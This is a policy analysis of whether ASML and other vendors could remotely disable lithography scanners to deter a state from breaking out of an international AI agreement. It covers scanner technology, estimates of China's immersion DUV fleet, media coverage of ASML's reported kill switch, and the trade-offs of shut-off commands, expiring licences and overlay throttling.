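# Remote disablement of lithography tools as a deterrent to breakout from an AI agreement

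## Scanners, their vendors and what breakout means

A lithography scanner uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, the thin discs that are cut into chips. All advanced chips, including those that train and run AI models, are made with scanners, and very few companies build scanners. ASML of the Netherlands makes all of the most advanced ones and most of the previous generation, and journalists have reported that it can shut some of them off remotely.

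This power could support an international agreement on AI. Suppose governments agree to limit and count AI chips, and one of them later withdraws and uses its declared chip factories to make chips nobody else can count. The scanners in those factories would still depend, to some degree, on the foreign company that sold them. If the company could stop the scanners or let them decay, the government might gain little by leaving, and knowing this might persuade it to stay. How far this reasoning holds depends first on what the scanners do and who has them.

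### How a scanner prints a chip

A chip factory, or fab, builds a chip in layers. For each layer the fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical. The scanner sends light by way of a mask that carries the layer's pattern, lenses or mirrors shrink the image, and the wafer moves underneath so that the same pattern lands on it again and again. Other machines etch the pattern into the wafer and add new material, and then the wafer goes back to a scanner for the next layer. A 7 nm logic chip goes through more than 80 of these lithography steps, according to Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). (Logic chips do the calculating, while memory chips store data. "7 nm" names a generation of manufacturing and doesn't measure any particular part of the chip.)

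A textbook formula gives the finest detail that a scanner can print in one exposure:

R = k₁ × λ / NA

Here R is half the distance from one line to the next, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can handle. The fab can lower the factor k₁ through its choice of masks and chemistry, but not below the physical limit of 0.25.

Immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet) scanners use 193 nm light and hold a layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer. The water raises the numerical aperture to 1.35, above the limit of 1 for a lens in air. At that aperture, the finest possible resolution is about 36 nm, and ASML's immersion machines come within a couple of nanometres of it. EUV (extreme ultraviolet) scanners use 13.5 nm light. ASML gives a resolution of 13 nm for its standard EUV machines and 8 nm for the newest ones, which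 have a higher numerical aperture.

EUV light is hard to make and steer. A laser produces it by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin every second, and because almost every material absorbs it, the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses. According to Fedasiuk and Torres, an EUV machine costs $150 million to $400 million and has over 100,000 parts. Immersion scanners are also difficult to build. The wafer moves so fast that bubbles form in the water, and the first wafers from ASML's prototypes had more than 30,000 defects, according to the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips. A leading fab needs both kinds of machine, because EUV prints only the most intricate layers and DUV prints the rest. Losing its immersion scanners would therefore also halt an EUV fab.

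Fabs can use multipatterning to print features smaller than an immersion scanner's single-exposure limit. They split one dense layer into two or more sparser patterns and print them in turn, so that the lines of each pattern fall into the gaps left by the others. ChinaTalk's *Litho World & Commerce* notes that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC made its first 7 nm chips this way, before EUV was ready. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, was selling 7 nm chips by 2022 without any EUV machines.

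Repeated exposures take more scanner time and spoil more chips. On a 7 nm design, about a dozen of the most critical layers need two to four exposures each. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that a Chinese fab spends one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. The penalty is larger at 5 nm. They cite estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's, with yields (the share of chips that work) as low as 20 percent. A company that has to make a profit would mostly find this unattractive, but a state in a hurry might accept it.

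Multipatterning also depends on overlay, the accuracy with which one printed pattern lines up with those below it. If the second set of lines lands a few nanometres to one side, it can touch the first set and ruin the circuit. The NXT:1980i, the ASML immersion model that China owns in the largest numbers, holds overlay to 2.5 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (2026). The newer NXT:2100i holds it to 1.5 nm, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Fabs can improve overlay by restricting which scanners a wafer may pass through, measuring more often and redoing bad exposures, though ChinaTalk says they use these methods sparingly because of the cost or the risk. A scanner whose overlay has drifted may still print coarse 28 nm chips well, so a neglected machine can become unusable for AI chips long before it stops running.

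### The companies behind the machines

ASML has no competitor in EUV, and Fedasiuk and Torres credit it with 90 percent of immersion DUV shipments. Nikon of Japan accounts for nearly all the rest. In *Lithography War* (2026), @lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in the trade, considers Nikon's immersion scanners as good as ASML's but says Nikon still can't get them into advanced fabs. Canon, also Japanese, sells non-immersion DUV machines. The Chinese state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna began producing immersion scanners in July 2026 and plans to make about five that year and roughly 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. The story's source says the machine is far behind ASML's.

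The vendors depend on a few suppliers that are about as hard to replace as they are. Cymer, a Californian company that ASML bought, makes light sources. Carl Zeiss SMT in Germany makes the lenses and mirrors for ASML's scanners. A decision to cut off a fleet of scanners would therefore involve companies in at least three countries, even if every scanner came from ASML, which is Dutch.

### Who holds which scanners

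China has no confirmed EUV scanner. ASML told Reuters that it has never sold one to a customer there (story reposted on the industry forum SemiWiki). *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality for country's chip sector* (Liu, 2026) reported that a June 2026 rumour that a machine had reached China met with ridicule. China relies on immersion DUV to make AI chips. According to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, China's most advanced chip generation is 7 nm, while TSMC now produces at 2 nm.

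The best public count of those immersion scanners comes from a report published on 26 September 2026 by the Center for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington think tank. In it, Nicholas Brown, a former US export control official, and Saif Khan, a former technology adviser at the White House and the Commerce Department, estimate that Chinese-owned fabs imported about 343 ASML immersion scanners between 2012 and the first quarter of 2026. The Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's article on the report, *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备*, breaks the total down into about 270 of the NXT:1980i type, 28 of more advanced types and about 45 older ones. Brown and Khan think that Chinese fabs bought about 90 NXT:1980i machines in 2024 and 89 in 2025, together more than half of the total, for over $13 billion.

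The figure is best treated with care because it counts imports without subtracting machines that fabs have since retired or re-exported. Tom's Hardware also points out that outsiders don't know how many of the advanced machines are running. Nor can the yearly numbers be derived from ASML's accounts. ASML sold 129 immersion scanners worldwide in 2024 and 131 in 2025, so if Brown and Khan are right, Chinese firms bought 70 percent of them in 2024 and 68 percent in 2025. That is possible, since China accounted for 41 percent of ASML's total system sales by value in 2024 and 33 percent in 2025. Fedasiuk and Torres also estimate about 90 machines for 2024, but they multiplied ASML's global sales by a 70 percent Chinese share, so their estimate is a weak check on Brown and Khan's.

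A smaller problem is that ASML has never made a scanner with the exact name NXT:1980i. The label probably combines the NXT:1980Di and the faster NXT:1980Fi. The two press accounts also disagree about the 28 most advanced machines. Tom's Hardware lists 22 NXT:2050i and six NXT:2000i, while Lianhe Zaobao lists a mix of NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. Brown and Khan use their figures to argue for a complete ban on immersion sales to China, so they have some interest in the number being large.

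Other omissions bias the count downward. It leaves out scanners in foreign-owned fabs in China, which the state could seize during a breakout. It also leaves out Nikon scanners, although Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* quotes a supply chain executive as saying that most Chinese production lines still run on ASML or Nikon machines. In November 2026, @lithos_graphein gave an estimate of 350 advanced scanners in operation, which may well be the same estimate rounded. Around 300 scanners seems a fair working assumption, but it is much less certain how many are in good enough condition for 7 nm work.

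States other than China could also withdraw from an agreement. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan all have access to EUV scanners, and Intel runs them in the United States and Ireland. Any of these states would start with better machines than China has, but would depend more heavily on ASML, the only company that can service an EUV scanner. If the United States withdrew, it would have jurisdiction over one of ASML's key suppliers, Cymer, which is in California.

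### Breakout from a declared factory

The fullest published draft of an AI agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. The paper uses "breakout" for a party's attempt to create superintelligence before anyone else can stop it. In the narrower sense that matters for scanners, breakout is a state's rush to make forbidden or uncounted AI chips after it leaves or breaks an agreement. The state uses factories that it had declared and that inspectors knew well, so detection isn't the difficulty. Scher and colleagues concede that their methods for catching secret violations do nothing to prevent open ones. For those they rely on export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt the project.

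Switching a factory to AI chips is easier than it sounds, because the same scanners can make both ordinary chips and AI chips. Ball (2025) testified to the US House of Representatives that immersion scanners make both everyday 28 nm chips and export-controlled 7 nm chips. According to Brown and Khan, a company can upgrade an existing line, move whole scanners or key parts to another plant, or send half-finished wafers from one fab to another.

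Proposals for AI agreements cover chip production because chips are the part of AI that inspectors can count. Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow and suited to monitoring. Their paper, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, includes monitoring fabs as one way to establish how many chips exist. The 2025 draft includes lithography in its definition of "AI chip manufacturing equipment". Under Article VI, inspectors would follow each new chip from fabrication to installation, and AI chip production would halt at any plant they can't monitor. Transfers of chipmaking tools would need the consensus of an executive council, initially the United States and China, which would weigh the risk that the buyer would withdraw from the agreement.

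That last rule shows that the drafters had breakout in mind when they wrote about tools, but it covers only the sale of scanners, not those already installed. Scher and colleagues discuss disabling hardware in their notes on Article V, where they mean AI chips. They want the chips in a few declared sites partly so that other states can disable them if necessary, and they add that a credible prospect of this strengthens deterrence. Their rules for monitoring factories and transferring tools include no step for switching off a scanner. Scher and Thiergart leave enforcement out of their scope. Remote disablement of scanners extends the published reasoning from chips to the machines that make them.

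That extension would help answer an objection that Scher and colleagues consider, which is that an agreement that lets AI chips exist makes breakout too quick. They write that if the world decommissioned its AI chips and the supply chain behind them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They don't recommend this because it would sacrifice the safe uses of AI. Scanners that run normally while a state complies and stop when it leaves the agreement would provide some of that delay without closing any factory in advance.

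### Four levers

A vendor, or a government that can give it orders, has four ways to act on scanners it has already sold:

- With a shut-off command, the vendor sends an instruction that stops a working scanner.
- With a licence lock, software withholds a function or the whole machine unless a valid key from the vendor is present, and the key can be one that expires unless the vendor renews it.
- By refusing updates, the vendor leaves the scanner's software as it stands, with its faults and without later improvements.
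- By refusing parts and engineers, the vendor leaves the owner to diagnose, repair and calibrate the machine alone.

The third and fourth together make up service withdrawal, which is already under debate in export policy. The Dutch government still lets ASML service and repair equipment in China, according to Bits&Chips. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would ban the sale of immersion scanners to China, and its Senate version would also end their servicing.

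Any of the four could deter a state as a threat, before anyone carried it out. Deterrence by denial discourages a state by making its plan unlikely to succeed, while deterrence by punishment threatens it with harm whether or not the plan succeeds. Disabling scanners is mainly denial, since a state without scanners can't make the chips it left the agreement to make. It is also partly punishment, because the same machines print chips for cars, phones and factories, and the withdrawing state would lose those too.

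Denial is hard to achieve, though, because a breakout state needs its fabs to run only until it has enough chips. Brown and Khan estimate that one NXT:1980i, in a fab with enough supporting equipment, can support the production of over 100,000 chips a year equivalent to Huawei's Ascend 910C, a leading Chinese AI chip. If that is right and the rest of the fab kept up, disabling nine in ten of the 270 such scanners would leave 27, enough for 2.7 million chips a year. Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 Ascend-class chips in 2025, most of them built from a stock of dies that TSMC had made. The 2.7 million is a ceiling, because shortages of memory or packaging could limit output well before the scanners did, but a partial shutdown might still achieve little.

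The speed of disablement matters as much as the number of scanners affected. A shut-off command could in principle stop a fab at once, if it reached the machines and local engineers couldn't reverse it. Withdrawing service takes effect slowly. Fedasiuk and Torres say that immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months. ChinaTalk's *Lithography* says the machines often run for months without attention and for much longer before they need a spare part, though all of them would eventually stop. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, expects a loss of maintenance to make Beijing choose between maintaining old scanners and developing new ones, because it has a limited number of top lithography engineers. Losing service would therefore slow a breakout. To stop one, disablement would have to reduce output before the state had made the chips it wanted, and keep it down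 despite highly motivated engineers trying to restart the machines.

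## What journalists and companies have said about remote shut-off

Nearly everything journalists have written about a shut-off command in ASML's scanners goes back to one news story. Bloomberg Law published it on 21 May 2024 as *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan*, and the South African site TechCentral reprinted it in full. The story is about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, not AI agreements, and many later articles overstate what it reported.

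### Bloomberg's story of May 2024

Bloomberg's reporters relied on anonymous "people familiar with the matter" and attributed particular claims to two pairs of them. One pair said that US officials had privately raised the danger of a Chinese attack with Dutch and Taiwanese officials. The other pair said that the Dutch government had met ASML about the threat, that ASML had reassured officials that it could disable the machines remotely, and that the Netherlands had simulated an invasion to judge the risks better. Bloomberg therefore had at least four sources, but attributed the account of ASML's reassurance to only two of them.

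The machines were ASML's EUV scanners, and TSMC was their biggest buyer. Bloomberg reported that the scanners need regular servicing and updates, and that "as part of that" ASML can remotely force a shut-off that would act as a kill switch. Bloomberg did not say whether the command would travel over a permanent connection, arrive inside a software update or depend on something an engineer had set up earlier. Nor did its sources say whether ASML could reverse the shut-off, or how long local engineers would need to get round it. They did say that EUV scanners need so much upkeep that they quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. If so, a shut-off command would mainly bring forward a stoppage that would happen anyway once ASML stopped supplying parts.

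Bloomberg's story opens by reporting that both TSMC and ASML have "ways to disable" the machines. It doesn't explain TSMC's methods, which could be anything from a software command to physical sabotage. Bloomberg describes only ASML's method as remote, although the headline of one reprint, *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*, attributes this ability to both companies.

ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. The White House National Security Council and the US defence and commerce departments didn't respond. ASML also declined to comment for TNW's *Chip wars* (2024), which called it uncertain whether the company could shut off its tools remotely. ASML says its embedded software has millions of lines of code and steers and controls all its lithography systems. *Chip wars* guessed, without confirmation from anyone at ASML, that it was "not unlikely"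 that one of those lines held a kill switch.

Bloomberg's central claim is second-hand. Two people told reporters what ASML had told the Dutch government, and the story mentions no test or technical document supporting it. ASML had a reason to sound confident, since the Dutch government decides which scanners it may export, and officials had a reason to let the claim become public because it might discourage an invasion. According to *In case China invades Taiwan*, an article on the German technology site Heise, the publication of the claim should itself count as a warning to China.

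Still, the claim that ASML can shut off its machines remotely probably has some basis. ASML would take a serious risk if it gave its own government a false assurance about a possible war, and a company that updates a machine's software is well placed to stop it. It is harder to judge how well the shut-off would work against an owner who resists, because Bloomberg's scenario, an invasion of Taiwan, doesn't include one. TSMC doesn't want its fabs to serve an invader, so it would be on ASML's side until the soldiers arrived. In a breakout, the fab's owner would be working for the government that ASML was trying to stop, and that government would choose when the breakout began. Bloomberg noted that ASML offers some customers joint service contracts, under which they do part of the routine maintenance and can get into their own machines' systems. That access might help ASML in Taiwan, but in a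 breakout it would help the owner resist the shut-off.

### How the story changed in retelling

Other outlets soon repeated the story, and several changed it in ways that would matter to anyone planning to rely on the switch.

Some outlets changed Bloomberg's account of the switch. Bloomberg had described an ability that applies to ASML's whole EUV line, and had not mentioned a special installation for TSMC. DatacenterDynamics, a trade publication, wrote that ASML had reportedly installed a kill switch in a single EUV machine sold to TSMC, and was believed to have added it during servicing. APH Networks' *TSMC's Lithography Machines Have a Remote Kill Switch in Case China Invades* describes the switch as built directly into the hardware. Tom's Hardware made the strongest claim in its headline, *TSMC's EUV machines are equipped with a remote self-destruct*. A self-destruct mechanism would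 wreck the machine, whereas engineers might be able to restart one that software had halted. Techzine's *ASML chip machines can be remotely disabled* limited the claim to the newest generation of EUV scanners, High-NA.

OECD's *ASML Can Remotely Disable EUV Lithography to Cripple TSMC* (2024), an entry in an international register of AI incidents, calls the shut-off an "AI-enabled capability" on the grounds that EUV scanners need AI-driven maintenance. Bloomberg's sources did not say this. The register labels the summary as AI-generated.

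Other retellings changed who had said or done what. Heise wrote that ASML had reassured the US government, but it had reassured the Dutch one. PC Gamer's *The world's largest chipmaker could flip a kill switch* attributed the anonymous claim to the companies themselves, although both had declined to comment. DatacenterDynamics attributed the invasion simulations to ASML, although the Netherlands ran them. APH Networks wrote that ASML had been running simulated shutdowns on its machines, whereas Bloomberg had reported only that a government had worked through a war scenario. APH Networks's error is the most misleading, because a reader could conclude that ASML had tested the switch and found that it worked.

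A third group of changes made the ability to disable the machines sound like a decision to do so. Bloomberg reported no decision by ASML or any government about when to use the switch. But the Bangkok Post's edited version of Bloomberg's text opens with "Plans are in place", and Capital Brief's headline, *ASML and TMSC will remotely disable chip machines if China invades Taiwan*, replaced "can" with "will". That difference would matter a great deal to a state deciding whether to leave an agreement.

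All these articles rely on the same story, which has two anonymous sources, so a policy paper that cites three or four of them still has only those two sources for its main point.

### The TSMC chairman's remark

Bloomberg ended its story with a remark by Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, who had told CNN that nobody could control TSMC by force and that an invasion would leave its factory "non-operable". Bloomberg presented this as a hint that an invader would find the machines out of order. The remark seems to allude to the kill switch because it comes at the end of an article about one.

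In the interview, Liu argued that a fab stops when its foreign partners stop helping, which is service withdrawal together with an embargo on supplies. A longer extract in DatacenterDynamics quotes him as saying that the factory "depends on the real-time connection to the outside world". He listed materials, chemicals, spare parts and the diagnosis of engineering software, which come from Europe, Japan and the United States, but didn't mention a switch. The interview was also older than later reports suggested. CNN broadcast it on 31 July 2022, as Central News Agency's *TSMC 'non-operable' if China invades Taiwan* (2022) shows, almost two years before Bloomberg's story. Bloomberg dated it to September, and the Taipei Times (2024) made this "September last year", meaning 2023.

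Liu's remark is still useful because it is a named executive's public account of how much a leading fab relies on outside help, including help with software. But Liu had an obvious interest in telling Beijing that it would gain nothing by seizing his company. His argument also fits an invasion better than a breakout. An invader would inherit whatever stocks were on site and a workforce that might refuse to cooperate, whereas a state breaking out with its own declared factories would keep its engineers and could stockpile parts and chemicals before announcing anything.

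American officials publicly discussed the same danger but did not mention a remedy. DatacenterDynamics reported that in May 2024 Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, told a congressional committee that a Chinese seizure of TSMC would be "absolutely devastating" for the United States. It also noted that US military academics had earlier proposed that Taiwan destroy its own chip factories if China invaded. The idea of making the factories worthless to an attacker was therefore already public when Bloomberg's sources described a way to do it remotely.

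### ASML's account of its EUV fleet in 2026

In a series of meetings in 2026, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML executives that Washington believed an EUV scanner could be operating in China. According to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026), the company thinks it close to impossible for anyone to move an EUV scanner unnoticed, let alone run one without ASML's knowledge, because the scanners are about the size of a school bus, weigh some 180 tonnes and need constant servicing. ASML also told Reuters that it had never shipped any component or module specially designed for an EUV machine to China, Shah, Dey and Peverieri reported in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*.

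After a meeting with Lutnick in April, ASML wrote a document for American officials under the heading "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China". Bloomberg reviewed it, and the main points appear in a summary by Jacobs, in *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*:

- 314 EUV machines are in use worldwide and customers have decommissioned another 26. None of them is in China.
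- ASML automatically detects "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" in the fleet.
- Customers can't remove, transport or relocate an EUV system without ASML, because moving one takes specialised handling procedures.

Other accounts agree with this. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* also gives the total of 340, and adds that ASML monitors the machines online and that its own engineers handle the components it ships to customers' fabs. According to *US says ASML's top chip tool may be in China*, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in an interview some weeks before the dispute became public that the company tracks every machine it has ever shipped. These accounts aren't independent confirmation, though, because all of this information comes from ASML.

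The document is good evidence that ASML has a live connection to most or all of the EUV fleet, which a shut-off command sent over a network would need, but not that ASML can stop a scanner. Monitoring requires the machine to send measurements to the vendor. A customer could allow that and still block incoming instructions, which a remote shut-off depends on. The machine would also have to accept the instruction and act on it, and the owner would have to be unable to cancel it.

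Detecting a lost connection is a particularly weak form of control. If an owner unplugs a scanner, ASML learns that it is offline but can no longer send it a command. This would matter less if EUV scanners were built to stop by themselves after losing contact, but the passages Jacobs quotes don't say that they are. He nevertheless concludes that the scanners "effectively remain under the company's oversight" for their whole working lives, and the line under his headline says that ASML tracks them all in real time. The passages support only the narrower claim that ASML notices when a scanner behaves strangely or goes offline, and relies on the difficulty of moving a scanner to be sure that nobody has taken it elsewhere.

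The published passages don't mention a shut-off, which is a little surprising. ASML was trying to calm officials who feared that China was running an EUV scanner, and saying it could turn off any stray machine would have helped. ASML may be unable to do so once someone has disconnected the scanner, it may have wanted to avoid advertising a kill switch to its customers, or Bloomberg may not have quoted the relevant lines. The omission is therefore only slight evidence against a powerful switch.

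Monitoring could still help an AI agreement modestly. A government preparing to leave would want to disconnect its scanners first. If several stopped sending data in the same week, ASML would notice and could warn the other parties. That might give them days or weeks of notice, though it wouldn't stop the scanners.

### Why US officials doubted ASML

Senior officials in Washington told Bloomberg anonymously that, despite ASML's assurances, they thought the company wasn't acting in good faith. According to Jacobs, they said they had evidence that ASML had shipped Chinese customers specialised transport equipment and other components for use with EUV systems. ASML denied shipping any EUV-specific equipment to China. The officials wouldn't show any records, saying the information was sensitive, and they didn't say they had proof that a complete machine was in China.

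If the allegation were true, the transport equipment would matter because ASML's claim that nobody can relocate a scanner without the company depends partly on ASML controlling the means of moving one. So far, little evidence supports the allegation. People briefed on Lutnick's claim described it to The Economist as "unverified" yet "not unfounded", which is hard to assess without knowing what they saw. Many industry experts thought it highly unlikely that a whole EUV machine had reached China, though some believed that components might have arrived through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said in July 2026 that his government wasn't investigating the allegation.

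In this dispute, ASML had its reputation and its remaining Chinese business to defend. The officials wanted tighter controls on that business, and complained that ASML had hurried some DUV shipments to China before earlier restrictions took effect. Under an AI agreement, other governments would have to rely on ASML's word about where its scanners are and what it can do to them, and in 2026 part of the US government didn't trust its word about where they were.

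### The scanners that China has

Bloomberg's sources described a remote shut-off for EUV scanners, and the 2026 document is also about the EUV fleet. Neither contains a comparable claim about DUV scanners. Bloomberg's story also has no such claim about Nikon, Canon or the big makers of other chipmaking equipment (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, and Tokyo Electron in Japan). Some of these companies may have similar powers over their machines, but the reports about ASML's EUV scanners are not evidence that they do.

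This gap is large because the reported switch covers none of the roughly 343 immersion scanners that Brown and Khan count in Chinese imports. Bloomberg's story mentioned that a 2023 Huawei smartphone used a chip made with older ASML machines. The Economist reported that some American experts expect China to make millions of advanced chips by multipatterning on DUV scanners. If China left an AI agreement tomorrow and used its declared fabs to make AI chips, it would be relying on machines that nobody has publicly claimed they can switch off.

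The switch would affect only states that run ASML's EUV scanners, so on the public evidence it gives ASML more power over America and its allies than over China. In an agreement between Washington and Beijing, remote shut-off would therefore be a stronger guarantee of American compliance than of Chinese compliance. It could also matter if China left an agreement and then seized fabs in Taiwan, which is close to the case that Bloomberg's sources had in mind. It wouldn't work on EUV scanners that China built itself.

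ASML might be able to shut off its DUV tools remotely and not have disclosed it. The company's description of its embedded software covers all its lithography systems, including DUV, so a shut-off command is at least conceivable. ASML would also have good commercial reasons not to disclose one. Its DUV-related exports to China brought in about a third of its revenue in 2025, according to The Economist, and Chinese fabs would be unhappy to learn that a Dutch company could stop their production. A government that knew of such a switch might also prefer to keep it secret, although the switch couldn't deter anyone who didn't know about it.

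In the MATCH Act, American lawmakers are openly pursuing service withdrawal, which works more slowly than remote shut-off. This doesn't prove that no off switch exists, because the bill's supporters want lasting limits on Chinese chipmaking, not an emergency stop. But no company or official has made a public case for remote shut-off of the scanners most relevant to a Chinese breakout, so that case has to rest on how the machines are built and connected.

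## How a scanner could be disabled from a distance

A vendor can disable a scanner remotely by sending it an instruction or by withholding something it needs. ASML hasn't confirmed that it can do either, so outsiders have to reason from what ASML and others have published about the machines.

### What a vendor has to work with

The first way to disable a scanner is through its control software. This software moves the wafer and fires the light source, so it can also stop doing either. Industrial machines normally halt themselves when a sensor reports a fault, and a vendor could add another condition for halting. This is a fairly safe inference, but ASML's description of the software, quoted by TNW (2024), doesn't mention a stop command.

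A scanner also depends on calibration data. ChinaTalk's *Lithography*, written by a pseudonymous lithography engineer, attributes many improvements in the overlay of ASML's scanners to software, such as a new correction algorithm or a way to take more measurements. Since no two machines have identical lenses and moving parts, each scanner presumably needs its own corrections, which go out of date as parts wear or are replaced. A vendor that controlled the corrections could make a scanner print badly without stopping it.

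But some of the corrections come from the fab. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a US export control rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, describes two kinds of measuring machine that improve overlay. One measures the shape of a wafer, typically so that the scanner can adjust before exposing it. The other measures overlay after the fab has developed the light-sensitive layer, and typically sends the result back to the scanner. An owner with good measuring machines can therefore make some overlay corrections without the vendor's help.

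The monitoring that Jacobs described requires a live link to ASML's EUV scanners, but there is weaker evidence that immersion DUV scanners have a similar link. ChinaTalk's pseudonymous engineer writes that every scanner in China is "accounted for by ASML and monitored by the factory", and assumes that ASML can send them software updates from its own factories. This is one person's account, and "the factory" could mean the chip factory that owns the scanner. Still, it suggests that people in the industry consider remote updates to DUV scanners normal.

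Any such link has to pass through the owner's network. A fab has good reason to restrict the link, because its manufacturing recipes are trade secrets and a computer virus could halt production. The owner can filter the traffic or close the link. Some fabs may keep their scanners on an isolated network and have engineers carry updates in by hand. It isn't clear how many Chinese fabs already do this, but any of them could start within hours.

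Isolating the network doesn't keep out software that the owner chooses to install. TNW took Bloomberg's story to mean that ASML could enable a shutdown through the updates machines need during maintenance. If so, ASML could do this without a permanent connection, as long as the customer kept accepting updates. A government planning a breakout could tell its fabs to stop accepting them.

### A shut-off command

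A shut-off command is the simplest design. The scanner runs normally until the command arrives. The main risk before then is that a hacker or a disloyal employee sends it.

A remote shutdown command works only if the scanner is connected when the command is sent, and disconnecting a scanner from the network takes no skill. Suppose a state leaves an AI agreement and disconnects all its scanners on day 0, before announcing anything. A command sent on day 1 reaches none of them, and the fabs continue at full output until parts or calibration become a problem.

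The vendor could try to disable the scanners before their owners disconnect them, but it would then be stopping the factories of a state that was still in the agreement, based on intelligence that might be wrong. A mistake would give that state a strong reason to leave. The agreement could also forbid owners to disconnect their scanners from the network. Disconnection would then be a clearer warning, but the scanners would keep working.

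### An expiring licence

A scanner could also run on a licence that expires unless it is renewed with a new key. If the owner cuts the connection, no new key arrives and the scanner stops by itself. The key could be a small file that an engineer carries into the fab, so this design also works on an isolated network.

For example, the vendor could issue each scanner a 30-day licence and renew it on the day it expires. If the state breaks out of the agreement, the vendor stops renewing, and each scanner runs until its current licence expires, which could be almost immediately or up to 30 days later. If the expiry dates are evenly spread, scanners run for another 15 days on average. If the vendor renews every licence on the same date, the state can break out the day after a renewal and get nearly 30 days from every machine.

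Brown and Khan estimate that one NXT:1980i can support over 100,000 AI chips a year. At that rate, China's 270 or so scanners of that type could support about 1.1 million chips in 15 days and 2.2 million in 30, provided the production lines were already full of half-finished AI chips on day 0. A common rule of thumb in the industry is that a wafer needs a day or more for each layer. A 7 nm wafer needs more than 80 lithography steps, so one started on day 0 would be less than half finished on day 30. If inspectors had made sure that the fabs made only ordinary chips until day 0, a 30-day licence might leave the state with almost no finished AI chips.

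This suggests that the licence should last less time than it takes to make a chip, perhaps much less. Shorter licences mean more renewals, though, and any renewal can fail. The table shows the trade-off for 270 scanners. It assumes, for illustration, that one renewal in a thousand fails and that nobody fixes the failure before the scanner stops.

| Length of licence | Longest run after renewals end | Average run, with expiry dates evenly spread | Renewals per year | False stops per year |
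|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7 days | 3.5 days | about 14,100 | 14 |
| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days | about 3,300 | 3 |
| 180 days | 180 days | 90 days | about 550 | 0.5 |

The vendor can reduce false stops by renewing licences early. If it renewed a 30-day licence every week, a scanner would stop only after four renewals in a row had failed. But a state breaking out of the agreement would then have at least 23 days left on every scanner, instead of anywhere from 0 to 30.

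A licence could also limit the number of passes the scanner makes over wafers, instead of the number of days it runs. Fedasiuk and Torres, in a report for the American Enterprise Institute, put the theoretical maximum for one immersion scanner at 2.4 million passes per year. A licence for 200,000 passes would last about a month at that rate, and running the machine harder wouldn't give the owner any more passes. An ordinary fab would take longer to use them up, but a fab could also save passes for a breakout, so the vendor would probably want a time limit as well.

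A fault in the vendor's licensing system would also affect every customer at once. If the vendor renewed 30-day licences on their last day, nine of the 270 scanners would come up for renewal each day, so a two-day outage would stop 18 of them. Anyone who broke into the system could do far more damage. ASML's *Customer support* advertises that the company fills more than 99 percent of requests for parts within 24 hours and keeps spares close to customers to minimise unexpected downtime. Customers who pay for that reliability would not welcome another source of downtime.

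Many chipmakers would refuse to buy a scanner with an expiring licence, because it would let a Dutch company, and any government able to give it orders, decide every month whether their factory could run. Buyers of immersion scanners could turn to Nikon. Buyers of EUV scanners have no other supplier, so ASML could probably impose the licence on them more easily. The design would then be easiest to introduce on machines that China doesn't have, which are also the ones reported to have a remote switch.

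Nobody has publicly reported that the scanners already in Chinese fabs need a licence that expires, so a vendor would have to add one through a software update, and the owners would have to accept it. An AI agreement could make acceptance a condition of joining, with inspectors watching the installation, or ASML could make it a condition of further service. China would have to agree in advance to let a foreign company stop its factories. It might do so if America accepted the same terms for its own scanners, but this would be a large concession for either country.

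### Overlay throttling

A vendor could also leave the scanner running but make it less accurate. ChinaTalk's engineer proposed this around September 2024, after Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government would let ASML's export licences for certain spare parts expire at the end of the year. The affected scanners were already in China, but their overlay was too good for ASML to sell more of them there. The engineer suggested that ASML could use a software update to limit their overlay to 2.5 nm, the level of the scanners it could still sell. Nvidia had done something similar when it made weaker AI chips for China to stay within US limits.

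The proposal had advantages for both sides. It would be quick and cheap, and Chinese fabs could keep earning money from their machines. The scanners would keep their high throughput (the number of wafers they process per hour), which US rules didn't then restrict. If Washington relaxed its limits, ASML could restore the overlay with another update. It could do the same if a Chinese fab sold a scanner to a company such as TSMC, so the machine would keep its resale value.

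The owner accepts an update that makes the scanner worse because refusing it would mean losing spare parts. In a breakout, the state has already given up on parts and service, so it has no reason to accept the update. Like a shut-off command, throttling after day 0 fails because the owner disconnects the scanner from the network and installs nothing.

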